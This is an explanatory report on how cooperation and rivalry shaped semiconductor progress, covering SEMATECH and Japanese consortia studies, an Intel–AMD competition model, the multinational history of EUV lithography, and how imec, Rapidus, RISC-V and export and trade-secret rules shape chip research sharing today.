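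It is much harder to show that SEMATECH caused the faster schedule. The industry sped up worldwide, so there are no unaffected companies to use as a comparison, and Flamm acknowledges that competition was increasing everywhere. He also has a personal connection to SEMATECH, as one of the US officials who devised the policy of opening it to foreign firms.

Rivalry seems to have kept chipmakers on the two-year schedule once it had begun. New nodes were expensive, and there were repeated calls to return to a three-year interval, but a company that slowed down alone would have lost sales to any rival that did not. Suppliers knew from the roadmap when they had to be ready, and competition gave chipmakers good reason not to be late. The speed-up is therefore the best evidence that consortia help chip progress, and fairly good evidence that competition does too.

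### Japan's consortia

SEMATECH was partly an imitation of Japan's VLSI project, named after "very large-scale integration", which means packing huge numbers of transistors onto one chip. From 1976 to 1980 the Japanese government and five companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) paid for joint research on making such chips. American firms had about two-thirds of the world chip market in the mid-1970s, but by 1985 they had lost the lead to Japan. Most observers thought the project had helped Japanese companies a great deal, though Flamm and Wang cite at least one later historian who disagrees. The five companies were already large and capable, and nobody knows how they would have done without the project.

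Economists can learn more from later consortia because there were so many. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) studied about 145 government-backed consortia formed between 1980 and 1992 in all industries, not just chips. Japanese patent officials matched each consortium's goals to categories of patents. The economists could then count each member's patents in the targeted technology before, during and after the project, and compare the counts with those of similar companies that had not joined.

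In Branstetter and Sakakibara's first comparison, members applied for roughly 60 per cent more patents in the targeted field during a consortium's first year than other companies did, even after allowing for earlier patenting and research budgets. But a company tends to join consortia in fields where it is already strong. After controlling for all lasting differences of this kind, they found a gain of about 5 per cent, which is statistically significant and much more believable. They measured this gain with patents granted in the United States, because Japanese firms applied there only for their more promising ideas.

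However, patents are an imperfect measure of success. Members' lead over other firms shrank as the typical consortium neared its end, then grew again. Until 1990, many of the patents from joint research belonged to the consortium rather than the company whose engineers made the discovery, so some companies may have kept their best ideas to themselves until the consortium closed.

Branstetter and Sakakibara also asked which designs did better:

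- Consortia got better results when members worked on similar technologies, as measured by the overlap between their patents. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity went with about 14 per cent more American patents per member.
- They tended to do worse when members sold competing products, but this result disappeared in some of the tests.
- Basic research did better than applied research. This result comes from a survey of research managers that covered only 53 consortia.
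- Having a central laboratory or tight central management made no clear difference, and neither did a bigger budget.

These results agree with the theory fairly well, since companies with similar technology can learn more from one another. The advantage of basic research may be exaggerated, though. Research that was one standard deviation more basic went with about a third more patents, which is a lot when the average consortium added only 5 per cent. Basic projects may have been in fields where everyone was patenting more, and the economists could not rule this out with their survey data. The effect of budgets may look weak because the economists did not know how much each company spent and had to divide each budget equally among members and years.

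Their earlier paper, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), found that companies that often joined consortia increased their research spending and got more out of it. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, seem to have spent less on research. The difference may come from the choice of partners. The Japanese government tried to bring together companies with complementary strengths, and such shared research can make a company's own projects more worthwhile, as in Flamm and Wang's example.

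### Would Intel have innovated faster without AMD?

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies the effect of competition by modelling the PC processor industry with and without AMD. This comparison required a model because Intel and AMD together sold about 95 per cent of PC processors throughout the 1990s and early 2000s, so the industry could not be observed without competition between them.

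In the model, each company sets a price and a research budget every quarter. Research either succeeds, in which case the company's best chip becomes about 20 per cent faster, or it fails. The chance of success is

ax / (1 + ax)

where x is the research budget and a is how productive the company's research is. A company that has fallen behind has a higher a, because it can learn from the leader. PC owners compare the new chips with the one they already have and decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better. Goettler and Gordon chose the model's unknown values so that it would reproduce the average prices, market shares, research budgets and speed improvements of 1993 to 2004. They then ran it under different conditions.

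| | Chance of a better top chip each quarter | Average price | Research per quarter | Benefit to consumers | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 60% | $194 | $0.83 billion | $2,978 billion | $408 billion |
| Two companies like Intel | 50% | $147 | $0.65 billion | $3,012 billion | $400 billion |
| Intel alone | 62% | $297 | $1.67 billion | $2,857 billion | $567 billion |
| Ideal planner | 87% | $44 | $6.67 billion | $4,032 billion | −$267 billion |

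The last two columns are totals over many years, with later years discounted. The ideal planner sets prices and research to maximise the two totals combined.

Intel alone would have innovated 4.2 per cent faster than Intel and AMD did as competitors. Processors rarely wear out, so a company without rivals still has to compete with the chips it has already sold. If its new chips are no better, people stop buying. Having no rivals also lets it charge more for each upgrade, which makes research more profitable.

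Consumers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been 50 per cent higher. Intel's extra profit would have slightly exceeded their loss, so the monopoly is worse overall only if a dollar lost by consumers matters more than a dollar gained by Intel. The monopoly would also have spent twice as much on research to innovate only slightly faster. With Intel's estimated a of 0.001 per million dollars, a budget of $1,672 million gives a chance of innovating of 1.67/2.67, or about 63 per cent, which is close to the figure in the table, while half that budget gives 46 per cent.

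The conclusion that monopoly speeds up innovation is fragile. It reverses if enough people are buying their first computer, because a monopolist with plenty of new customers has less need to persuade existing owners to upgrade. The market for AI accelerators is growing much faster than the PC market did, so the result may not apply to Nvidia. The result also depends on how much knowledge leaks between companies. In simulations with two equal companies, competition led to faster innovation than monopoly when a moderate amount leaked, but slower innovation when none or a great deal did. Without leakage, a company that falls far behind eventually gives up.

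These results depend on the model, since Goettler and Gordon never observed the industry without AMD. A statistical test rejects the model as an exact description of the data, which is normal for models this simple. The estimated rise in prices is 50 per cent, so a fair amount of error would still leave an increase. The 4.2 per cent difference in the rate of innovation is small enough to be the result of error, so it is safer to say that removing AMD might have made little difference to innovation.

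### Evidence from other hardware

Studies of related products are more favorable to competition. Copeland and Shapiro, in *The Impact of Competition on Technology Adoption*, compared Apple, which had little competition in its own market, with the many companies that made IBM-compatible PCs. The PC makers adopted new technology more often, replaced their models sooner and cut prices faster as each model aged. In their model, competition is the main reason for these differences. But these companies were mostly deciding when to use components invented by others, so the study is about how quickly innovations reach customers.

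Hard disks allow a better test because the number of companies actually changed. About a dozen manufacturers merged or left the market over twenty years until only three remained. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) found that innovation increases with the number of competitors, then levels off. They concluded that regulators are about right to block mergers once three or fewer firms remain. Their 2016 draft put the threshold at five, so the exact number depends on how the model is built.

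Established companies can also be reluctant to replace their own products. In an early draft of a study of hard disk makers from 1981 to 1998, Igami estimated that this reluctance explained at least half of established companies' delay, relative to new ones, in adopting a new generation of disks. In Goettler and Gordon's model, by contrast, Intel readily replaces its own products because it has to improve its chips to sell any upgrades.

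Igami and colleagues (2025) studied flat-panel displays, another industry in which a few companies compete fiercely and build expensive factories, mostly in East Asia. The average cost of making a square metre of panel fell by 77 per cent between 2001 and 2011, from $3,015 to $692. Intense rivalry is therefore compatible with very fast progress, but the fall in costs does not show how much rivalry contributed.

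### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

None of these studies compares cooperation directly with competition. SEMATECH's members kept competing for customers, and Intel and AMD had licensed much of their technology to each other. The consortium studies estimate the effect of adding some joint research among rivals, while the competition studies estimate the effect of having fewer rivals, holding the amount of shared knowledge fixed. A government could promote both cooperation and competition, for example by supporting joint research on chipmaking tools while blocking mergers between chipmakers.

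The studies also measure different things. A 5 per cent increase in patents cannot be compared with a 4.2 per cent change in how often processors improve, since many patents are worth little and many improvements are never patented. Hardly any research on consortia examines prices. The evidence of gains to buyers is better for rivalry, partly because economists have looked for it there. There is no strong case that either did more to speed up the technology, and the two-year schedule of the late 1990s probably needed both.

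Selection is a problem in all of these studies. Strong companies are more likely to join consortia, and governments tend to start them in promising fields. Comparing a company with its own past removes lasting differences between companies, but it doesn't help if the company joined because it was about to invest more in that field anyway. In studies of competition, the number of rivals may be a result of innovation, since a company that improves its products quickly can drive others out. Structural models like Goettler and Gordon's avoid some of these problems by simulating the alternatives, but their results then depend on assumptions about how companies behave.

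The results are even harder to apply to international consortia. SEMATECH was meant to help American companies win back sales from Japanese ones. A study that compares its members with other American firms leaves out any harm to foreign companies, which a consortium that includes those companies would have to count. SEMATECH's national purpose also limited its choice of partners. It tried to rescue GCA when the strongest makers of lithography machines were Japanese, and CSIS notes that it never managed to build a supply chain from American firms alone. An international consortium can work with the best supplier in any country, which should make its research more productive.

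A single government paid half of SEMATECH's costs, while an international consortium may need several governments to agree on who pays and where the laboratory goes. The benefits may also go to countries other than the one that paid. Flamm observed in 2009 that the regional government of Flanders had supported the research centre imec since 1984, yet Belgium still had no major chip factory.

SEMATECH became international in the late 1990s, and by the early 2000s five of its 13 corporate members were foreign. That would be the most relevant period to study, but it is also one of the hardest, because the members by then accounted for a much larger share of the world's chip sales than in 1987, which left fewer comparable companies outside the consortium.

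## How did research in several countries lead to EUV lithography?

EUV lithography is probably the best-documented case of chip research that crossed borders. A Japanese engineer focused the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, and phones containing chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019. In between, companies and governments repeatedly had to decide whether to work with foreign rivals, and those decisions partly explain why only one company now sells EUV machines.

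### From NTT to the American weapons laboratories

In the mid-1980s Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, wanted to print chips with X-rays but had no lens or mirror that could focus them. According to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile from the international optics society SPIE, he found a solution in a paper on mirrors built from many very thin layers. Each layer reflects a little light, and if the thickness is right the reflections add up. Kinoshita presented his first images in 1986 to a sceptical audience. NTT was more interested in other kinds of lithography, but it let him continue with about five colleagues.

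American researchers also struggled to win support for EUV lithography at first. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a study for the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes a proposal that Bell Labs made to the US government in 1986. The reviewers replied that chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres. Standard EUV machines now print features about an eighth of that size.

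Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, took up Kinoshita's work and proposed a complete system in 1988. Their experience with lasers and reflective coatings came from research on nuclear fusion and defence. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the project, William Brinkman of Bell Labs then persuaded the Department of Energy to pay for research at Livermore and a second weapons laboratory, Sandia.

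Exchanges with Japan were informal. Kinoshita's group built a two-mirror system with Tinsley, an American company that had worked on the Hubble telescope's optics, and in 1993 he organised a US-Japan meeting for about 50 researchers. They had little to lose by sharing results because nobody had a product to protect yet.

### Intel pays for the laboratories

In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy cut its budget and stopped funding EUV. Intel had already approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992, and it now paid to keep the laboratory teams together. In 1997 it founded the EUV LLC consortium with two other American chipmakers, AMD and Motorola. Solid State Technology's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reports that the companies would pay $250 million over three years, covering all the laboratories' costs. Other American companies could join for at least $5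 million. Sandia and Livermore would each get 45 per cent of the money and Lawrence Berkeley, a civilian laboratory, 10 per cent. The programme eventually ran for six years, and later estimates put its cost at $270 million to $300 million.

The contract was a "cooperative research and development agreement", a form that Congress had created to get inventions out of federal laboratories. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report for Congress, describes the rules. A laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but may not give the company money. The two sides agree in advance who will own any inventions. The government always keeps a free licence for its own use, and in exceptional circumstances it can make the owner license an invention to others. Laboratories must give preference to partners that promise to manufacture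 in the United States.

EUV LLC got the commercial rights to what the laboratories invented under the contract, and its members would get priority access to the machines. This was a good bargain for them, because taxpayers had already paid for the early research. The energy secretary, Federico Peña, admitted that the public would get no direct return on that money.

### Which toolmakers could join?

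The members of EUV LLC made chips, so they needed another company to turn the research into a machine they could buy. By January 1998 they were negotiating licences with several toolmakers, including Nikon. Schacht and McLoughlin put Nikon's share of the market at 50 per cent, Canon's at 29, ASML's at 10 and the combined share of all the American firms at less than 10.

Critics worried that Nikon would take technology from American laboratories and use it to drive its American competitors out of business. Supporters answered that the chipmakers were paying and should be free to choose the best manufacturer. They also thought export controls and the rules on American manufacturing gave enough protection. The government would not let the consortium license the technology to the Japanese companies.

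That left Silicon Valley Group, an American toolmaker with about 5 per cent of the market. Hacker writes in *How ASML took over the world* that the chipmakers thought it too risky to depend on such a small supplier. Intel pushed to admit ASML, which joined in 1999. In return, VerWey reports, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55 per cent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers and share what it learned from its European research. According to Hacker, the components promise was never enforced. The German chipmaker Infineon also joined for $10 million, despite the US Commerce Department's objections.

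Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000), in *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, judged the contract better designed and managed than earlier ones of its kind, but thought it showed how hard it is to combine political and economic goals. The chipmakers wanted several strong suppliers, but the government wanted to keep Japanese suppliers from getting stronger.

In the late 1990s, nobody knew that EUV would win. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked it fourth, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported that when ASML joined EUV LLC, it was also working on electron beams with two American companies and on ion beams in a European programme. Working on several methods at once roughly fits Nelson's argument for parallel projects. ASML dropped electron beams in 2001 because they were slower and EUV looked likely to last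 for more generations of chips.

The laboratories finished their prototype, the Engineering Test Stand, in the same year. It weighed 10 tons and printed with light produced by firing a laser at xenon, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation* and the conference paper *EUV Engineering Test Stand*. Today's machines fire the laser at tin instead.

Also in 2001, ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last major American lithography company, for $1.6 billion. A US national security review delayed the purchase and forced ASML to sell Silicon Valley Group's Tinsley unit, but the deal still gave the company a foreign owner, which critics of foreign participation had wanted to avoid. Silicon Valley Group's former chief executive, Papken Der Torossian, recalled in interviews described by SemiWiki that Philips had offered him ASML for $60 million in 1992, but he didn't have the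 cash.

### Europe and Japan

The European and Japanese programmes started in 1998 and, unlike EUV LLC, received direct public funding. ASML led the European programme, EUCLIDES, with Zeiss and the British company Oxford Instruments. Dutch and German research institutes contributed expertise in plasma, measurement and coatings. EUCLIDES was small, but by 2000 Zeiss and the German institute Fraunhofer IWS were making progress on the mirror coatings.

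In Japan, Kinoshita coordinated a programme with ten chipmakers and two equipment suppliers. A second body, which included Nikon and Canon, followed in 2002 to develop optics and complete machines. But Canon put much of its effort into X-rays until 2001, and Nikon kept working on electron beams until 2005. Both were also much more secretive than ASML, according to Hacker, and had to solve more problems themselves. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

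### Why it took until 2019

ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, to the research centre imec in Belgium and a college in Albany, New York. The company had once hoped chipmakers would be using EUV in production by then. In 2001 toolmakers were quoting $15 million to $20 million for a machine, but the first pre-production model, which went to Samsung in 2010, cost $120 million.

The hardest problem was the light source. The mirrors absorb nearly all the light before it reaches the wafer, so a weak source makes the machine very slow. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, but as late as 2013 its American supplier Cymer reported a little over 10 watts. Cymer reached 250 watts by hitting each droplet of tin with two laser pulses. The first flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The machine does this 50,000 times a second with a laser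 from TRUMPF.

Masks and optics had to stay extremely clean. Lennie Klebanoff, who led Sandia's work on contamination, compared the requirement for masks to allowing nothing bigger than a basketball on an area the size of the continental United States. Photoresists had to print sharp lines with very little light. NIST's *Next Generation Lithography* (2011), a white paper by staff from Cymer, Berkeley and SEMATECH, still proposed more research on the source, resists and masks.

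Meanwhile, chipmakers kept finding ways to print smaller features with DUV, which made EUV less urgent. But DUV was an inefficient substitute. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip needs nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it.

In 2012 ASML, short of money, asked its largest customers to invest. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23 per cent of the company between them, with limited voting rights. Most of the money paid for the shares, and ASML (2012) said that it would return those proceeds to its other shareholders, though accounts of the deal often count the whole sum, about $4 billion from Intel alone, as money for EUV. The three companies contributed €1.38 billion to research over five years, with €829 million from Intel and €276 million each from TSMC and Samsung. According to Evertiq's *Intel buys into ASML* (2012), €553 million of Intel's share was for tools to handle 450-millimetre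 wafers, a larger size that the industry later shelved. So EUV got at most about €830 million, or €165 million a year, when ASML's own research budget was rising past $1 billion a year.

ASML then agreed to buy Cymer for €1.95 billion (ASML, 2012). Authorities in the United States, Taiwan, Germany, Israel and Japan cleared the sale before it closed in May 2013. ASML also bought 24.9 per cent of Zeiss's chip-optics business. It did not buy TRUMPF, but TRUMPF's vice-chairman has called the two a "virtually merged company".

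The final development work took place largely in customers' factories. Apple was pressing TSMC for better chips, and TSMC's engineers worked with ASML's until a machine could process 500 wafers a day for a month. They halved the size of the tin droplets, which left less debris on the mirror that collects the light, so the machine ran for longer between repairs. *Next year there’ll be smartphones with EUV chips*, a TRUMPF interview, dates the turning point to 2016. Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products three years later.

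### What the publications show

VerWey tried to trace the people behind EUV, the technology in the machines ASML sells, through a technical handbook written mostly by leading participants. Its history of the years up to 1996 is by Kinoshita, the Japanese pioneer of the field, who names about 300 people he considered important contributors. Roughly 225 of them, or three-quarters, were in the United States, 45 in Japan and 30 in Europe. About 60 per cent worked in industry, 30 per cent in government-supported laboratories and 10 per cent in universities.

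The handbook cites 1,035 publications from the period up to 2017, written by more than 2,800 authors. The number of publications peaked around 1993 and 2006, and fell steeply after each peak as technical problems accumulated.

VerWey's conclusion that the field moved decisively from academia to industry once the consortia began is plausible, but the numbers don't really support it. Most of the early researchers already worked in industry, and VerWey has no breakdown by employer or country for the later ones. A database search suggests there were about 5,200 publications between 1997 and 2017, so the handbook covers only a fraction. Publications are also a poor guide to commercial work. Comparatively few papers deal with the light source, the hardest part of the machine, perhaps because the companies kept their results secret.

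### Collaboration, rivalry and monopoly

Gwyn and Wurm (2008), in *EUV LLC*, say that without the consortium, American research would have stopped around 1997 and EUV would never have become an option for making chips. Gwyn ran the programme, so he is not a neutral source. He is probably right about the American research, since Congress had refused to pay for it. But ASML, Zeiss and several Japanese companies were also working on EUV, and might have developed it later without American help. It is more plausible that no single country could have developed it as quickly. The finished machine combined German optics and lasers with an American light source. ASML took part in both the European and the American programmes, while Nikon and Canon were excluded from the American one, which had the most money.

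Rivalry between chipmakers explains much of the private funding for EUV. Intel could charge high prices because its processors were ahead of everyone else's, so it had a lot to lose if chips stopped improving. In 2003, during an industry slump, it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep Nikon working on EUV, and put $20 million into Cymer. Yet Intel's rivals were the first to use EUV in products. Much of the benefit of Intel's spending therefore went to other companies, and a company that cared only about beating TSMC and Samsung would have been wise to spend less.

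Governments funded most of the early American work, and the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $1 billion on advanced lithography of all kinds between 1991 and 2005. Hacker cites an estimate that the industry had put more than $20 billion into EUV by 2014. Money from the consortium and the 2012 research contributions comes to less than a tenth of that. Toolmakers and their suppliers must have provided most of the rest, and ASML's share presumably came from selling DUV machines to competing chipmakers.

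Even the former head of EUV LLC supports the claim that pooling produced a monopoly. VerWey quotes the former head as saying that the ban on licensing Japanese suppliers prevented "a robust competitive environment" for EUV. On this view, the monopoly resulted from excluding those suppliers rather than from sharing research. If the consortium had also licensed its results to Nikon and Canon, there might have been two or three suppliers.

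The world might have ended up with only one maker of EUV machines in any case. Nikon still had its own EUV programme in 2007, when it expected to ship machines to Intel and to a Japanese joint venture, but it gave up mostly because of delays and cost. By then ASML was winning the DUV market because it had chosen immersion, while Nikon had spent years on a different wavelength that failed. ASML therefore had far more income to spend on EUV. Even in 2026, customers worldwide buy fewer than 20 EUV machines in a typical quarter. It is hard to see how two companies could each have recovered billions in research spending from so few sales, although competition might have lowered prices.

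The history can't settle any of this, because there was only one successful EUV programme and nobody can rerun it with Nikon included or without Intel's money. People also study EUV because it worked, and they would think much less of research consortia if they studied X-ray lithography instead. Solid State Technology reported in 1997 that companies and governments had spent about $1 billion on X-ray lithography over 15 years, some of it through a consortium that included IBM and Motorola. No chipmaker uses the technology for mass production today.

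### High-NA EUV

ASML has developed the next version, the high-NA machine, mainly through its own network of suppliers, without a new consortium like EUV LLC. High-NA machines have larger mirrors that collect more light, so they print finer features than standard ones. Zeiss had to find new ways to make and measure those mirrors. ASML builds the module that holds the mask in Wilton, Connecticut, at a site it acquired with Silicon Valley Group, so some of the work stayed in the United States.

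Intel received the first High-NA EUV machine in December 2023. The following year, ASML and imec opened a joint laboratory in the Netherlands where chipmakers can try the technology before their own machines arrive. Nvidia's Rubin doesn't depend on High-NA, because TSMC makes the chip with standard EUV machines.

The US government has tried to regain a larger role in EUV research. In October 2024 it announced $825 million for a centre in Albany where researchers and companies would share ASML's full range of EUV machines (van Gerven, 2024, *US sets up national EUV center in New York*). In December 2025 it agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup that wants to replace the tin droplets with a free-electron laser, which makes light by sending fast electrons past magnets. The government will take a stake in xLight, which it never had in EUV LLC (van Gerven, 2025, *XLight gets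 federal boost for EUV source*).

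## How do companies and countries share chip research today?

EUV LLC existed to develop a single technology. Most shared chip research now goes through permanent centres, and the best known is imec in Leuven, Belgium. Rival chipmakers work together there because the contracts set out who owns what. Projects that depend mainly on one government have been less reliable.

### How a company joins imec

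The regional government of Flanders founded imec in 1984 to help local companies, but there were too few of them, so the centre looked for partners abroad. In *Imec*, a report for CSIS, Shivakumar (2024) counts more than 600 industrial partners in 2021. TSMC, Samsung and Intel take part, but no major Chinese chip company does.

Most of the joint work happens in "Industrial Affiliation Programs", each of which covers one area of research. Joining works roughly like this:

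1. The company chooses its programmes. It can join one without the others, whereas SEMATECH's members had to commit to everything. A few "core partners" sign up more broadly. In 2003, for example, they could take part in all seven of imec's programmes for the coming 45-nanometre generation.
2. It pays a fee. It may also contribute engineers, materials or equipment. Toolmakers have good reason to lend machines, because the other partners then test them.
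3. It gets access to imec's "background", the knowledge and patents that imec already has in that area.
4. Its engineers work beside imec's own staff and those of other partners.
5. Imec owns the "foreground", meaning the new results, and licenses it to every company in the programme. Each company negotiates how much it wants to take away. An exclusive licence usually costs extra, and imec may ask for royalties on later sales.

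The results then become part of the existing knowledge that imec brings to future programmes. Suppose two rival chipmakers join a programme on a new transistor, and the researchers find a better way to etch it. Both chipmakers can license the method. A company that joined only the packaging programme has no right to license it, though it might get access later by paying to join a follow-up programme.

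Companies keep their production recipes and product designs in-house. For help with private work, they can sign a separate two-party contract with imec or run their own experiments on its production line. Imec made sensor chips for ASML's EUV machines this way.

Imec's contracts for ICON, a smaller programme for Flemish projects, show how detailed the rules can be. They give partners access rights one work package at a time. In its guidance, Imec also tells partners not to bring in open-source code whose licence could impose conditions on other partners' work.

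Imec's income was €1,217 million in 2025, with 69.5 per cent from sources other than public funding, according to its *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026). Divided equally among 600 partners, that part would be about €1.4 million each, though the total includes income from services such as making prototypes, and a large chipmaker surely pays far more than a small supplier.

In Kamien and colleagues' model, companies that share results but set their own budgets are tempted to let others pay. Imec addresses this problem by requiring a company to pay before it gets a licence. Researchers from core partners also review each project twice a year, so the companies have some say over how imec spends their money.

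Competitors find imec easier to trust because Belgium has no large chip company for it to favour. Luc Van den hove, imec's former chief executive, said it had a reputation as the "Switzerland of semiconductors". But its neutrality has limits. In October 2026 imec signed a five-year agreement with Belgium's defence ministry to develop military and dual-use technology (The Brussels Times, *Belgian defence sector signs 'historic' agreement with domestic tech research centre*, 2026).

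Flanders gave imec €160 million in 2025, although most of imec's partners are foreign. Shivakumar cites an independent 2020 analysis that found each euro of Flemish money added €7 to the Belgian economy and brought back €3.70 in taxes. Such estimates deserve some caution because they depend heavily on what imec's researchers would otherwise have been doing.

### Agreeing on dates

Companies can also coordinate research without doing any of it together. In the late 1990s the American chip industry invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help write the roadmap it had used with SEMATECH. The result was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, first published in 1999. Volunteers from companies, universities and laboratories wrote it, and anyone could read it for free.

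Its tables listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, year by year. A white cell meant that a solution already existed, a yellow cell meant that engineers knew of one that factories could use, and a red cell meant that nobody knew of one. A photoresist maker could look up a red cell several years ahead and see what to work on and by when.

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors became less useful as the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell to three. TSMC, Samsung and Intel can agree schedules privately with their suppliers and have little reason to share their plans with one another. The roadmap's last edition was for 2015. Its successor, the IEEE's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, starts from what data centres, phones and other systems will need and works back to the chips. It still gives researchers a useful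 list of unsolved problems, but it probably has much less influence than the original on when companies invest.

### Pilot lines in Europe and Japan

The European Chips Act of 2023 pays for pilot lines that companies and universities from across the EU can use. The EU and national governments share the public cost. The first five lines each have a speciality: the most advanced chips at imec, low-power chips in France, packaging in Germany, power electronics in Italy and light-based chips in Spain. Dividing the work this way avoids buying the same machines several times and gives more governments a reason to support the programme.

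Imec's NanoIC line is for developing chip technology beyond 2 nanometres. Shivakumar puts its funding at €1.4 billion from the EU and Flanders and €1.1 billion from industry. According to imec, ASML agreed in March 2025 to install its full range of machines there. A year later, 26 European university groups formed a consortium to design chips for NanoIC's technologies.

Japan's Rapidus is a company that brings in foreign research so it can manufacture 2-nanometre chips itself. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, invested ¥7.3 billion when it started in 2022. By spring 2025 the Japanese government had committed up to ¥1.7 trillion, so taxpayers bear most of the risk.

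IBM supplies Rapidus with its transistor technology and has trained Rapidus engineers at its research site in Albany. Rapidus is also a core partner of imec, where it can learn about EUV and other general methods. IBM provides something closer to a complete chipmaking process, while much of what Rapidus learns at imec is also available to TSMC.

Rapidus reported working 2-nanometre transistors from its pilot line in Hokkaido in July 2025 and planned mass production for 2027. But making a working transistor is much easier than running a factory with good yields. Its partners, IBM and Imec, can't give it the experience that TSMC gets from making millions of wafers, and IBM sold its own chip factories a decade ago. Telecompaper's *Imec sets up Hokkaido base for semiconductor, photonics research* reports that Imec is setting up a research centre in Hokkaido with support from Japan's economy ministry.

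### Packaging materials and open designs

Suppliers of packaging materials and tools need one another's products to test their own. In 2025 the Japanese chemical company Resonac formed a consortium of 27 companies, called JOINT3, to make interposers on rectangular panels instead of round wafers. Its members include Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials and Synopsys. Each panel measures 515 by 510 millimetres, about 3.7 times the area of a standard wafer. Rectangular interposers also waste less space at the edges of a panel than at the edges of a round wafer.

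A company with a new insulating film can use the shared line to test whether the film survives the other members' etching, plating and inspection. Most of the members' products complement one another, like those of ASML and Zeiss, so the members lose few sales by doing research together.

RISC-V is an instruction set, like Arm's, that companies can share without a joint laboratory. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, and anyone can use it without paying a licence fee. Companies can keep their RISC-V processor designs private. A non-profit association manages the standard. Large companies pay up to $250,000 a year for a seat on its board, while individuals can join free. Nvidia uses small RISC-V processors as controllers inside its GPUs, and many Chinese companies have adopted the standard because no foreign supplier can withdraw their licence.

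RISC-V International moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members who worried about American trade restrictions. In 2023 some members of Congress called for limits on American cooperation with China on RISC-V. Such limits could keep American engineers out of the discussions, but the specifications already published would remain public. An instruction set is also only a small part of an AI accelerator, and a designer who uses one still needs to develop a fast processor and find a foundry to make it.

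### Who publishes chip research?

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that authors at Chinese institutions contributed to about 34 per cent of papers on chip design and manufacturing from 2018 to 2023, compared with 18 per cent for Europe and 15 per cent for the United States. Chinese institutions contributed to about half of the most highly cited papers. China's share has been rising. In 2023, China had more papers than the United States for the first time at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, the main meeting for chip designers.

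China's share of chip papers can grow without more research across borders. As a country trains more chip researchers, they can find more of their co-authors at home, so the proportion of papers with foreign partners may fall even if the number rises. Much of companies' own work also does not appear in papers, as was the case with EUV. China's lead in publications is therefore compatible with its absence from imec's list of major partners.

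### Secrets and the people who know them

A toolmaker has an ordinary reason to want a chipmaker's secrets, since its machines have to work well in the chipmaker's process. In the best-known recent case, an engineer who had worked on yield at TSMC moved to Tokyo Electron, a TSMC supplier. 快科技's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that from mid-2023 he met former colleagues in restaurants and private homes and persuaded them to log in to TSMC's database. They photographed the screen with phones, obtaining more than ten confidential documents. The leak involved TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Prosecutors said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron win more orders from TSMC, according to The Standard of Hong Kong.

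In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Three other TSMC engineers got six, three and two years, and a Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended sentence for destroying evidence. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit T$150 million, about $5 million. According to Chen's *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*, the company maintained that no confidential data had been leaked.

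All the sentences are now final. Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit said in May that it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*), and Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals on 30 July (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*). The fine is tiny for a company of Tokyo Electron's size, so the prison terms are probably the stronger deterrent. They were possible partly because prosecutors used Taiwan's National Security Act, which treats advanced chipmaking methods as more than a private company's property.

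Tokyo Electron also has a legal way to learn what future processes will need, through a joint programme with imec. The programme helped develop the equipment for coating wafers with EUV photoresist. iConnect007's *Imec, Tokyo Electron Extend Partnership to Accelerate the Development of Beyond-2nm Nodes* describes plans to work on high-NA printing and on etching and deposition for new transistors. A toolmaker can learn a lot about the next generation from such a programme, but not a customer's exact recipe.

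One of the main ways research centres' results reach industry is through people changing jobs, so the centres can't simply stop them from leaving. CHIMES, an American university consortium for chip packaging, started with $32.7 million from a programme run by industry and the defence research agency DARPA. In four years it supported 187 students and postdoctoral researchers, and 85 of the students went to work for chip companies (CHIMES). To protect confidential information, employers rely on confidentiality agreements, limits on who can open which files, and records of who opened them. Imec also sets security rules for suppliers that handle its information. These measures wouldn't reliably stop someone with permission to read a document from photographing it, but the records make it easier to catch them.

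### Security checks and competition law

Governments also restrict who may take part. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer inside the United States can count as exporting it to that engineer's country. A laboratory may therefore need a licence before two of its own researchers can discuss a project. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it associates with China's military.

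Imec checks its partners against sanctions lists, keeps records of the checks and trains its staff in export rules. The checks work best when the company or technology is already on a list. They are less useful for early research, because nobody knows yet what it will lead to. Stricter checks would catch more risky cases, but they would also turn away harmless researchers and slow the centre's work.

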